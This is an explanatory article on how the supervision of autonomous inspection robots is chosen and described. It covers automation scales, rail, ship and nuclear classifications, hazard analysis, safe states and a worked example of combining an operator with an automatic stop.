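# Human supervision and operator communication for autonomous inspection robots

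## Inspection robots and the people who supervise them

An autonomous inspection robot travels around an asset and collects data on its condition without continuous human control. The asset may be a pier, a nuclear store, a stretch of railway or a mine, and the robot may roll, walk, swim or fly. Such robots are no longer rare. Boston Dynamics reports that customers have more than 1,500 of its four-legged Spot robots, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap for robots directed by general-purpose AI models.

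An autonomous inspection robot still has an operator, the person who directs or watches it, on site or from a distance. Supervision means watching the robot, or being available to it, with the power to intervene. An intervention is any action by the operator that changes what the robot is doing, from a stop command to full manual control. The level of supervision describes which functions a person performs, approves, watches or leaves to the robot, and how continuously. For example, a pilot who approves a drone's route and then follows its video supervises more closely than the owner of a submersible that transmits nothing until it surfaces.

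### Why send a robot

Inspection robots are usually used to keep people out of dangerous places. At an event covered by Robohub, speakers from SPRINT Robotics, an organisation concerned with robots for inspection and maintenance, listed safety as the first reason to use them, followed by efficiency and cost. They said robots reduce deaths and accidents at height, in confined spaces and under water. On nuclear sites the danger is radiation, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the nuclear sector as its example of where autonomy can keep people out of unsafe areas.

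The main danger to railway track workers is being hit by a train. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, has largely stopped sending people to work beside open lines with only a lookout for protection, and now closes more lines to trains while they work. This has made the work safer, but it depends on everyone knowing which line is closed. On 29 April 2025, a passenger train passed three track workers in a Surrey tunnel at 33 mph, and some of them had to stand against the wall or get into refuges. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) found in *Near miss with track workers at Bookham Tunnel* (2026) that they were walking in a different place from the one the signaller had closed to trains. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists four more similar near misses, as well as the death of a track worker struck by a train in Hertfordshire in March 2026. In *Chief Inspector's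 review*, Hines, the chief inspector of railways, calls track worker safety "a key concern".

A robot removes this exposure only if nobody has to walk out to place it, free it or fetch it back.

### From plan to report

An inspection has five steps: plan, travel, sense, interpret and report. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) illustrates most of them with a worked example in which a small wheeled robot patrols a nuclear storage facility. Its plan is a fixed sequence of four stopping points. It travels between them using laser ranging to detect obstacles and depth cameras to work out where it is. At each stop it measures the radiation level and sends the time-stamped reading to a remote monitoring station. The robot must follow the route in order, stay out of forbidden zones such as known radiation hot spots, and end the mission early if its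 battery runs low. A separate controller switches it between Patrol, Caution and Emergency Retrieval modes. In Caution mode it continues along the route at reduced speed.

The example is an illustration, not a deployed machine, but it is typical in leaving interpretation to people elsewhere. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* similarly describes a conventional inspection robot that repeats a preplanned route and records data for someone else to read.

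This division of work is changing. In April 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that reads the instruments Spot photographs on its rounds, such as pressure gauges and the glass tubes that show a liquid's level. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports that the model succeeded on 93% of instrument readings when it could zoom into the image and run code to measure proportions, and on 86% without that help. The previous version succeeded on 23%. Google has since demonstrated a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, controlling a real Spot after practising in a simulation that the model had built. The roadmap describes a possible next step, a robot that acts on what it reads. After an abnormal gauge reading, it would view the dial from a second position, inspect the connected valve, and send people a report with its evidence.

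Instrument reading improved greatly, but about seven readings in a hundred still failed in the company's own test. On a site with several hundred gauges, somebody needs a way to catch these failures.

### Movement and findings

Supervising a robot's movement is a different job from supervising its findings, which are what the robot or its software reports about the asset, such as a crack. A movement failure can make the robot hit something, get lost, or spread contamination beyond the affected area, whereas a missed finding leaves a defect in the structure that the report omits.

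Movement failures are usually obvious because the robot stops transmitting or an alarm sounds, and the operator may have only seconds to respond. A missed crack is harder to notice because the report looks the same as one for a sound pier. A reviewer can check the findings hours or days later, at a desk with enlarged images, and needs to know more about concrete or welds than about driving. The operator needs a stop button because reviewing photographs later cannot prevent a collision, but the button does not help the reviewer find missed defects.

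On 3 November 2025 a passenger train struck a landslip at Shap in Cumbria and derailed. The following month, with its investigation still open, RAIB warned that lineside monitoring equipment on the network may fail to detect a slope failure in some circumstances, and so may not supply the data that staff expect when they make safety decisions in extreme weather. This equipment is stationary and is not a robot, but an inspection robot can also be in the right place and still not give people the information they need.

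In a robot, each of the two kinds of failure can also lead to the other. The three requirements for the nuclear patrol robot concern its route, its forbidden zones and its battery. A robot with a faulty radiation sensor could meet all three and still transmit false readings from every stop. Because the controller is meant to respond to elevated radiation, the same fault might keep the robot in Patrol mode when it should slow down.

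### The people involved

Inspections often involve an analyst as well as an operator. The analyst examines the data and decides what it means for the asset. On a small job, one person may fill both roles, watching the robot's path while judging its pictures. Bystanders, such as track workers, divers and plant staff, are near the robot but do not direct it, and some may not know it is there.

British regulators use the term "dutyholder" for the organisation that is legally responsible for the work. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer owes duties to its own employees and to other people whom its work may put at risk, so the law covers both operators and bystanders. Responsibility is harder to assign when software makes some of the decisions. In *Assurance of Remote Inspection Robots*, McDermid warns of "liability gaps", in which nobody can properly attribute responsibility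 for an accident.

### Four safety terms

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors a similar definition in *Safety cases*, but it covers only nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. The dutyholder owns the safety case and remains legally responsible for it even when suppliers do much of the work. ONR rewrote its guidance in 2026 to make safety cases practical documents for running a site again, rather than paperwork for the regulator, according to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). "Assurance case" is a wider term that also includes arguments about properties other than safety.

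Hazard analysis is a systematic search for how a system could cause harm and why. Farrell and colleagues describe a hazard analysis for a drone that inspects underground mines. The main hazards were flying too close to a surface, hitting mine infrastructure or other objects, damaging the drone and, at worst, causing a fire or explosion. Mines have no satellite positioning, and the drone may also lose its radio signal, so the engineers had to consider what it would do without either.

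Their answer involved a safe state, a condition a robot can enter and hold without creating danger. For a ground robot, this often means stopping, and for a submersible it may mean surfacing. A drone cannot stop in mid-air for long, so the one in the mine retraces its path and lands.

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the British test for whether someone has reduced a risk enough. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive, quotes the 1949 Court of Appeal judgment behind the test, in which the owner weighs a risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. A dutyholder may refuse a further safety measure only when the money, time or trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), reduces the test to two questions: what more could the dutyholder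 do, and why should it not do it? Whether the dutyholder can afford the measure is not a factor. For an inspection robot, further measures might include a second operator, a lower speed or an extra sensor, and the dutyholder needs a reason for each one it rejects. In familiar situations, it can usually point to established good practice. In novel ones, ONR treats such practice as a starting point and expects a more detailed demonstration.

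### The Manchester workshop

On 2 September 2024, the Centre for Robotic Autonomy in Demanding and Long-Lasting Environments (CRADLE) brought six British regulatory and assurance bodies to the University of Manchester to discuss autonomous inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) records the event. The participants asked what makes it hard to assure the robots' safety, what evidence would help, and how an assurance case for an autonomous system needs to differ from an ordinary one. After talks from the six bodies, groups applied these questions to missions from different sectors.

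In the rail mission, the robot works on or beside the track, where it can spare people some of the exposure that the Bookham Tunnel crew had. It can also become an obstacle that a train could hit. RAIB investigated ten collisions between trains and obstacles from 2021 to 2025. Stopping, the obvious safe state for a ground robot, is not safe on a line open to traffic, so the operator has to know both that the robot has stopped and where it is.

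In the nuclear mission, the robot replaces people where radiation makes human entry undesirable. If it fails deep inside a store, the dutyholder must either leave it there or send people in to retrieve it. A recovery plan therefore belongs in the safety case from the start, along with measures to prevent breakdowns.

In the underwater mission, the operator lacks much of what an operator on land relies on. In a related case described by Farrell and colleagues, a low-cost submersible follows a pipe or cable while avoiding obstacles. It has no satellite positioning, communication is restricted, updates are slow, and currents push it about. A neural network labels what is in its sonar images. An operator who wanted to correct the submersible would have little information, and would get it late.

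Another case involved a drone. The level of supervision and clear communication between robot and operator were concerns across the sectors. Fisher (2021) had made a similar argument in *Remote Inspection*, to an audience whose members he expected would each think their own area special. He argued that radiation and weather differ from site to site, but navigation, object recognition, decision-making and human-robot interaction are largely the same.

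The workshop's conclusion deserves some weight because regulators and assurers took part in reaching it, but it is an anonymised summary of talks and group discussions, so a developer cannot tell which regulator wanted what. It lists needs, including the evidence that participants would expect, but gives no method for meeting them. One remark connects the two jobs of supervision: "SLAM errors could lead to missed inspections". SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) is how a robot builds a map while estimating its own position on it. If that estimate drifts, the robot may photograph one pillar twice and miss the next one, while appearing to move normally.

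The participants also left unresolved a tension between wanting proof that operators can intervene and wanting safety mechanisms that work when no one is overseeing the robot. Both are reasonable, but together they make it hard for a developer to decide how much of the safety case may rest on the operator. If the robot can protect itself well enough to run unattended, the operator's power to intervene adds little except cover for faults that nobody foresaw. Otherwise, the robot depends on a person who may be out of contact when it needs help.

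Fisher argues that communication links "will always fail", so a design must not rely on human control. That seems right for hazards that develop faster than a person can respond, or while the link is down. But a robot that has put itself into a safe state still needs an operator to decide what happens next, and on a railway line that decision may be urgent. It is probably sensible for developers to consider each hazard separately and assign it to the robot, the operator or both. To do that, they must be able to state exactly how much the robot does alone, and engineers have devised several scales for this.

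## Scales for describing how much a robot does alone

The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control remote submersibles, especially their arms and sensors. The usual method was teleoperation, in which an operator controls each of the robot's movements remotely. Murky water and signal delays made this difficult, and computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over some of the work. At about that time, MIT was developing a mechanical arm that an operator could teach to unscrew a nut and put it in a box. The operator could start the routine with one button and take back control by pulling on the control stick.

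The arm was neither manual nor fully automatic. Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels to counter the popular notion that a system had to be one or the other, according to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, and did not intend them as guidance for designers. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the ten levels in the form that people now usually quote. In paraphrase, they are:

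1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
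8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and decides whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and does everything, ignoring the person.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 describe who comes up with the options, levels 5 and 6 describe consent, and levels 7 to 9 describe how much the person hears afterwards. The scale doesn't measure how soon the person hears it. A ground robot that reports each action within a second and a submersible that hands over its log when it surfaces are both at level 7, although the submersible's operator may learn of a collision an hour late.

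### Splitting the job into functions

Parasuraman and colleagues changed the scale by rating four functions separately, each from low to high: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A drone that photographs a bridge on its own and leaves the pictures to an engineer would rate high on the first function and low on the second and third. The researchers wanted a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, the drone's engineer no longer climbs the bridge but has to judge it from whichever pictures someone else's software was programmed to take.

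Beer, Fisk and Rogers adapted the idea to robots in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). Their ten levels, from manual work to full autonomy, differ in whether the person or the robot senses, plans and acts. In assisted teleoperation, a person drives but the robot steers away from obstacles. In batch processing, the person makes the plan and the robot carries it out. In executive control, the person gives only a goal, such as a destination, and the robot does the rest.

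In supervisory control, one level above executive control, the robot does the whole task while a person watches continuously and can override it. A robot can therefore move up this scale and need more of a person's attention. That is reasonable if the scale measures what the robot does, but a buyer cannot infer staffing needs from the level.

*Robotic Supervised Autonomy* (Li, 2019) comes closer to rating staffing, with four levels of supervised autonomy. At the lowest, a person sets a target and the robot adjusts itself to reach it. The next two require continuous supervision, first for simple tasks and then for expert ones. At the fourth, the robot works alone and consults an expert when it calculates that it needs one. This depends on the robot detecting when it needs help, and a robot that has mistaken a crack for a shadow may not detect its error.

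### Rail grades, ship degrees and nuclear classes

The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) notes that equipment makers have tended to define levels of autonomy to fit their own industries. Regulators and standards bodies have done much the same.

Railways use grades of automation, which the international standard IEC 62290-1 defines for urban lines. At grade 0 the driver operates the train by sight. At grade 1 a person still drives, but equipment can stop the train if it goes too fast or passes a signal at danger. At grade 2 the train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab watches the line and handles the doors. London's Docklands Light Railway runs at grade 3, with an attendant on board and nobody in a cab. The Copenhagen Metro runs at grade 4, with no staff on the train and operators overseeing the line from a control room.

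The grade depends on whether staff or equipment perform each function on a list that includes driving, watching the track, closing the doors and handling emergencies. The list suits passenger trains, but a robot that inspects rails has no doors or passengers, and the list does not include judging the condition of a rail.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has used four degrees of ship autonomy. A ship of degree one has automated processes and decision support, with a crew on board ready to take over. At degree two, people control the ship from elsewhere but a crew remains on board. At degree three, people still control it from elsewhere, but no crew is on board. At degree four, the ship's operating system decides what to do by itself.

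In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for these ships. The code is meant to hold them to the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The trade publication gCaptain reports that the code covers the four degrees and, for now, only cargo ships. However, the code defines an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026), so the definition does not depend on a particular degree.

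The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* identifies an apparent contradiction in a proposed text of the code. A ship counts as autonomous if at least some of its functions run without human intervention, yet the code also requires human oversight and control. The definition and the requirement are compatible if "without intervention" means that nobody normally has to step in and "oversight" means that somebody could. They conflict for any function that nobody can reach while it is running, which is common under water.

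The nuclear classes come from Adelard, a British safety consultancy that ONR commissioned to study AI. They apply to the AI in a system and its authority over the rest. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) defines them as follows:

- Informative AI supplies information and leaves the interpretation to the operator. An example is software that retrieves documents.
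- Advisory AI suggests actions, which the operator must actively accept. Adelard also puts software that highlights a person on a security camera in this class.
- AI with limited control takes simple actions within a narrow scope, such as moving one actuator or changing a setting up to a fixed limit. An operator can step in or veto.
- Fully autonomous AI plans complex sequences of actions that affect several connected systems, probably with little oversight.

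The main division is between the first two classes, which take no action, and the last two, which do. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) also gives each class a risk rating.

This scale classifies AI more by what it can do than by how sophisticated it is. Face recognition that opens a door has only limited control, because opening the door is all it can do. A vehicle that plans its own route from sensor data is fully autonomous. By this reasoning, a small robot navigating an empty store would be in a higher class than AI that controls the flow through an important pipe, even if the AI controlling the pipe could cause a worse accident.

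### Where the scales do not line up

The table places five common arrangements on each scale. Some of the matches are approximate. The model from Parasuraman and colleagues has no column because it gives each arrangement four ratings.

| Arrangement | Sheridan and Verplank | Beer and colleagues | Rail grade | Ship degree | Nuclear class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person steers by remote control | 1 | Teleoperation | None | Two with a crew aboard, three without | None |
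| Software suggests an action and a person decides | 4 | Decision support | None | One | Advisory |
| The machine drives while a person on board watches and can stop it | About 6 | Supervisory control | 2 | One | Limited control or fully autonomous |
| The machine acts alone and reports afterwards | 7 | Executive control | About 4 | Four | Limited control or fully autonomous |
| The machine acts and nobody can intervene | 10 | Full autonomy | None | Four | Fully autonomous |

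Remote control is the hardest feature to compare across these scales. It takes up two of the four ship degrees, but the rail grades and nuclear classes don't include it. When a ship moves from degree two to degree three, its crew leaves, but its software makes no more decisions than before. The ship degrees partly describe whether people are on board, which matters at sea because a crew can fight a fire or start a pump by hand. An inspection robot never has anyone on board, so this distinction doesn't help classify it.

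The scales also differ at their highest levels. A grade 4 railway still has a control room, whereas level 10 on the 1978 scale involves no person at all. Degree four on the ship scale covers a ship that makes decisions by itself, whether or not someone ashore is monitoring it.

A supplier who offers a "level 4" robot has told the customer very little, because the meaning depends on the scale. On the 1978 scale, the computer only makes a suggestion. On the scale from Beer and colleagues, the robot carries out a plan that a person made, and on the railway scale, it has no staff on board.

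### Rating the pier robot

The underwater robot from the Manchester workshop is an example of rating a single machine. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* describes it as finding its own way around the piles of a pier, checking each one with cameras and pinching it with a two-finger gripper. It surfaces by itself if the battery runs low or something fails. People retrieve it and transfer the data, and software generates the report. These ratings assume that the operator cannot reach the robot during a dive and that an engineer reviews the report.

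| Function | Who does it | 1978 level | Nuclear class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | The robot, without approval | 7 | Fully autonomous |
| Choose what to examine | People choose the piles; either people or software choose the points to pinch | 1 or 7 | None or limited control |
| Grip the pile | The robot, ideally with a limit on its force | 7 | Limited control |
| Judge the pile's condition | Software proposes, an engineer decides | 4 | Advisory |
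| Surface after a fault | The robot, without approval | 7 | Limited control |

Most of the robot's functions are at level 7, so a data sheet would probably call the whole machine level 7 or "autonomous". The exception is judging the condition of the piles, which is the purpose of the inspection. An owner who saw only the number might assume that the robot could pass a pile as sound, and might not budget for an engineer. If the owner then planned repairs from the robot's reports without reviewing them, judging the piles would also rise to level 7, even though the robot had not changed.

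The second row has two ratings because the workshop's description leaves open whether a person or the software chooses the points to test. The robot pinches each pile at different heights or at "identified points of interest". An engineer could mark those points on a drawing before the dive, so that software has no part in the choice. But if the software picks them from its own images, it can overlook a damaged section and never test it. A developer would need to settle this before writing a safety case, and rating the function raises the question early.

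Gripping fits its nuclear class only partly. Its scope is narrow, as the class requires, but Adelard also expects some oversight from an operator who can veto the action, and here the operator learns of the grip only after the dive. The developer would have to replace the veto with something on the robot, such as a mechanical limit on how hard the fingers close. Li uses grasping as an example of an entry-level task, which has simple rules and a result that the robot can easily measure for itself. Deciding whether old timber will last another ten years is a specialist's task, and the robot has no similar way to tell when it is wrong.

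Surfacing has the same level as gripping, but for a different reason. At level 5, which sounds more cautious, the robot would need approval to surface. Without a link to the operator, it would wait on the seabed until its battery died.

Even at level 4, the engineer depends on the robot more than the level implies. Parasuraman and colleagues divide a task into four functions. When a pile is judged, the robot acquires the images, its software analyses them, the engineer makes the decision, and a repair crew acts on it. The engineer has full authority over the decision but can base it only on what the robot brought back. If the robot missed one side of a pile, the engineer has to notice that those images are missing.

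### Do levels mislead designers?

Some critics think it is harmful to picture automation as a ladder. A scale from 1 to 10 suggests that every increase in automation reduces human control, that higher levels are more advanced, and that designers should keep raising the level until no operator is needed. But automation can also increase an operator's control. A submersible that automatically holds its position against a current gives its operator more control over the inspection than one that drifts, because both hands are free for the camera and the arm. A designer who thinks only about reaching the next level may never consider features like this.

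The numbers also can't be treated as true measurements, because level 8 is not twice as automated as level 4, and averaging the pier robot's ratings would not give a useful result. It is also unclear whether levels predict how people behave. Responding to a critique by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They report a frustrating gap between the models' predictions and real-life observations, and want research to move away from constrained, artificial situations. This is a reason against using a level to forecast an operator's workload or alertness, but levels can still describe what a machine has permission to do.

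Adelard mentions one alternative, which classifies systems by how they choose their actions. Reactive systems stay within strict limits, rules-based systems combine regulations with a model of their surroundings, and principle-based systems can handle unexpected situations. This classification does not imply that people are there to be removed, but it does not describe what they do.

Levels of automation are easiest to defend when they apply to one function at a time. Participants at the Manchester workshop wanted developers to identify the level of automation of each function and the training it requires. Adelard likewise accepts that one system may show several levels, particularly when a single AI model performs several functions. With levels assigned this way, a buyer can compare two robots described as autonomous and find that only one requests permission before entering a confined space.

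The scales also help in writing requirements, where a difference of one level can be large. Suppose a ground robot reaches the door of a radioactive store. At level 5, it asks the operator for approval and waits. At level 6, it announces that it will go in after thirty seconds unless the operator objects. While the radio link works, the robot behaves almost identically at both levels. If the link fails just after the message goes out, the robot stays at the door at level 5 but goes in at level 6. A requirement worded only as "the operator shall supervise entry" permits both levels.

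## How safety practitioners choose the level of supervision

Safety practitioners choose the level of supervision based on the hazards of a particular job. A scale of autonomy describes how much a robot does alone, but it gives developers no basis for choosing one level over another. Practitioners work out what could go wrong, remove the hazards they can by design, add automatic protection, and then decide what a person must do about the hazards that remain. This process gives them a level of supervision for each function.

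The procedure below combines British nuclear practice, the evidence that participants at the Manchester workshop expected, and guidance from York. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* gives a fuller process for building the whole safety case. The example is the workshop's rail mission, in which a wheeled robot with cameras and laser ranging patrols the ground beside a railway, looking for landslips and overgrown vegetation. Any further details of the robot and site are hypothetical.

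### The task, the area and the functions

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, worked through a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a spent nuclear fuel pond. They began with the robot's specific task and location, because an analysis of its general behaviour cannot support a safety case by itself. They also wanted the analysis to cover normal and abnormal operation in every phase of the robot's life. For the lineside robot, that includes breakdowns in which someone has to walk out to retrieve it.

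The operating area needs limits that somebody can check. "Beside the railway" is too vague. "Between the boundary fence and a line three metres from the nearest rail, in daylight, on slopes below fifteen degrees" is better, although equipment can measure a slope more easily than it can judge whether there is enough light for a camera. For a limit that is hard to check, Adelard suggests that the developer either set a stricter one that equipment can check or change the surroundings, for example by installing lamps.

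The developer then lists the functions. The lineside robot follows a route, keeps away from the track, avoids people and obstacles, manages its battery, recognises landslips and reports them. The list also includes the work of railway staff who must act on the reports, and jobs that exist only because of the robot, such as cleaning its lenses. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), recommends identifying such new roles. It adds that when a function is given to a machine, a person usually has to monitor it, and that designers should take this task into account too.

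### Finding the hazards

One widely used technique is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. It looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, whether they come from software or from a person. The standard instructions are by Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, and Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the method into four steps:

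1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. Take each command in turn and identify when it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

For the lineside robot, the losses might be a death or injury, damage to a train, or a landslip that nobody hears about in time. A hazard is a state that comes before a loss, such as "the robot is in the space that a passing train needs". In the control structure, the operator sends the robot's software a route and can tell it to stop. The software controls the wheels and brakes, and sends position, video and battery readings back to the operator. The structure should also include the signaller, who controls the trains, because the operator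 may need to report an obstruction.

Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Here they are for stopping the lineside robot:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when safety requires it | The robot heads for the track and the operator does not stop it |
| Someone gives it when it causes danger | The operator stops the robot halfway across a track crossing |
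| It comes too early or too late | The stop command arrives after the robot has reached the track |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release on a slope and the robot rolls towards the rails |

In the last step, the analyst looks for causes. Thomas emphasises the "process model", a controller's picture of what it is controlling, because accidents often occur when that picture is wrong. For example, the operator might stop the robot on the crossing because the video is three seconds old and shows the robot still on the grass. Nothing has broken, and the operator has followed the instructions. The analyst can turn this scenario into a requirement, for example that the robot must finish crossing before it obeys an ordinary stop command.

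A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the parts of the design instead. A team takes each flow of data or material and applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other". For the robot's measured distance from the rail, the team uses "less" to consider what happens if the reading is too small, and "more" to consider the more dangerous case where it is too large.

Both techniques become harder to use when a component has learned its behaviour from data. Adelard notes that many hazard analyses depend on knowing how each component responds to its inputs and how it can fail, which engineers usually don't know for AI. It recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. For the lineside robot, a team could assume that the image software may give any object any label, and then work out how the rest of the robot would respond.

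### Removing hazards before giving them to people

Workshop participants expected evidence that developers had applied the hierarchy of control to autonomous equipment. Under this hierarchy, which is usual in safety engineering, developers first remove a hazard, then protect against it with equipment, and rely on people following procedures only for what is left. A route behind a solid barrier would keep the lineside robot off the track without anyone watching it. Where there is no room for a barrier, the robot could have an automatic stop.

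Automatic protection can be very simple. Anderson and Dennis surrounded their pond robot with whiskers that press small switches on contact and cut power to the propellers. The robot cannot steer around an obstacle this way, but engineers can analyse the mechanism and estimate how often it will fail. Verified software that steers the robot away would be more capable, but it needed tools that were not yet mature in 2023. Anderson and Dennis also warned that if a protection system acts too often, its parts wear out and operators may start to ignore or disable it.

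For the AI itself, Adelard describes three arguments that a developer can make:

- The system can tolerate any failure of the AI.
- Other equipment or people will prevent an AI failure from causing harm.
- The AI removes more serious risks than it introduces.

The same robot may need three different safety arguments. An error in counting bushes is tolerable, an automatic stop can prevent a navigation error from putting the robot on the track, and having fewer people walk beside trains may justify some of the remaining risk. Only the second argument might require an operator to step in.

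### What to leave to the operator

*Function Allocation Myths, Process and Emerging Methods*, from Idaho National Laboratory, starts dividing the work by asking whether complete automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, people and machines have to share the work. But if a hazard develops faster than anyone can respond, automation is mandatory, and if nobody can build that automation, the developer has to change the task because adding an operator will not help.

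The same reasoning applies to individual hazards. Adelard asks whether operators will have the time, experience and knowledge to recognise wrong information. They also need a working way to intervene. Even people who have all of this may wait for the machine to act, and in Volvo data on emergency braking cited by McDermid, only a third of drivers took control promptly. A developer might divide the lineside robot's hazards as follows:

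| Hazard | Design or automatic protection | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| The robot strays towards the track | Barrier where possible, automatic stop elsewhere | Decides whether it may restart |
| It breaks down near the track | Battery reserve, route with few crossings | Tells the signaller and arranges recovery |
| It meets a trespasser | Slows down, then stops at a set distance | Judges the situation and calls for help |
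| Its software misses a landslip | Repeated surveys of the same slope | Reviews the images |

The operator does most of their work once the robot has stopped. This suits people better, because they have some time to think about an unusual situation before judging it. Workshop participants noted that human-operated systems can often manage trespassers more effectively than autonomous ones.

The table also leads to different forms of oversight. Adelard distinguishes a human in command, where the system acts only on request, from a human in the loop, who approves key decisions, and a human on the loop, who watches and can step in. Adelard considers a human in the loop the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses of AI, but not necessarily for systems that must decide quickly. The lineside robot could stop without approval but need approval to restart.

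People other than operators can also affect safety. The Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Considering human/machine interactions* recommends looking for hazards that involve anyone in the same environment, and identifying the training people will need. For example, a track worker who does not know that the robot restarts by itself may stand in front of it.

### Choosing the safe state

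Adelard expects any automatic safety monitor to have a recovery strategy, which usually means reaching a safe state, handing control to something else, or both. Ordinary software can seldom do the AI's job, so control will probably pass to a person. The robot has to stay safe while that person works out what has happened, which may take a few minutes.

A robot may need different safe states in different parts of a site. On the grass, the lineside robot can brake and wait. On a crossing, it should continue to the nearer side before stopping, if it still can. On a slope, its brakes must hold without power, because it may have stopped due to a flat battery. Similarly, a submersible may be safe with its propellers off in a still pond but would drift in a current.

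The developer should check that the robot can reach the safe state while the fault is still present. For example, a robot that has lost its position cannot reliably drive to a refuge on its map. The developer should also check how often the robot will stop unnecessarily. Adelard warns that a system with many false alarms can stress operators and other equipment, even if it has no safety role.

### Combining an operator with an automatic stop

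This calculation uses invented numbers to show how much each protection contributes. Suppose the lineside robot has 10 dangerous encounters a year, meaning occasions when it would enter the trains' space unless stopped. The operator misses 1 in 10 of them, and the automatic stop fails 1 time in 100.

With the operator alone, there is 10 × 1/10 = 1 unprotected encounter a year. With the stop alone, there are 10 × 1/100 = 0.1. With both, there are 10 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 0.01, or one every hundred years. An unprotected encounter can cause a collision only if a train is also coming.

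Multiplying the two failure rates assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that the operator is no more likely to miss an encounter when the stop has failed. But if the operator and the stop rely on the same camera, mud on the lens would prevent the stop from detecting the rail and the operator from seeing it.

If the camera hides the danger in 1 encounter out of 200, and the two failure rates already include these cases, then in 10 encounters a year it causes both protections to fail 0.05 times. Both also fail for separate reasons about 0.005 times a year. The total is about 0.055 a year, or one unprotected encounter every 18 years instead of every 100. In the worst case, the camera causes every failure of the stop, and the operator can't see the danger each time.

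| Protection | Unprotected encounters a year |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 1 |
| Automatic stop alone | 0.1 |
| Both, failing independently | 0.01 |
| Both, with a shared camera that blinds them in 1 encounter out of 200 | About 0.055 |
| Both, with the shared camera causing every failure of the stop | 0.1 |

In the worst case, the operator adds no protection beyond the stop, even though each performs as well as before when tested alone. A team that tested them separately would miss the problem. This is probably why workshop participants wanted safety testing to show that the AI and the safety system are independent.

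The remedy is to give the stop function its own sensor. Anderson and Dennis did this in their more capable design, which adds a second sensor, such as ultrasound or laser ranging, to the image software and lets either one trigger avoidance. Both can still fail together from other shared causes, such as fog that affects cameras and lasers, or a fault in a common power supply.

Engineers also have to justify the failure probability assigned to the stop. The three regulators wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. An engineer might be able to justify 1 in 100 for a stop that uses switches and relays, but would find it much harder for one that depends on a neural network to recognise rails.

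### The regulators' regions and Adelard's tables

When nobody can calculate a failure rate, practitioners can still rank systems by how much assurance they need. The three regulators' paper classifies AI systems by the significance of a failure and the amount of autonomy, giving four regions. Region one has low significance and low autonomy, and may allow the most flexibility. Region two has low significance and high autonomy. In region three, a failure could seriously affect safety, but there is time to verify the AI's output before anyone acts on it. In region four, a failure is just as serious but a person may not be able to verify the output in time, so either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage.

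The regulators present the regions as a way to think about risk, and the paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance. They also show how a system can seem less significant than it is. In their example, AI recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine then has more needless trips, each of which can shut down the reactor and place extra demands on its safety systems.

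Adelard's March 2026 route map for ONR builds on this model. It divides autonomy into the four classes of its nuclear scale and rates the relative risk of each:

| | Informative | Advisory | Limited control | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk | Low | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are not absolute. Adelard points out that AI that only informs or advises operators could still pose a high risk if it misled them about a critical decision.

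Its other table combines the consequences of a failure with how easy the failure is to detect:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

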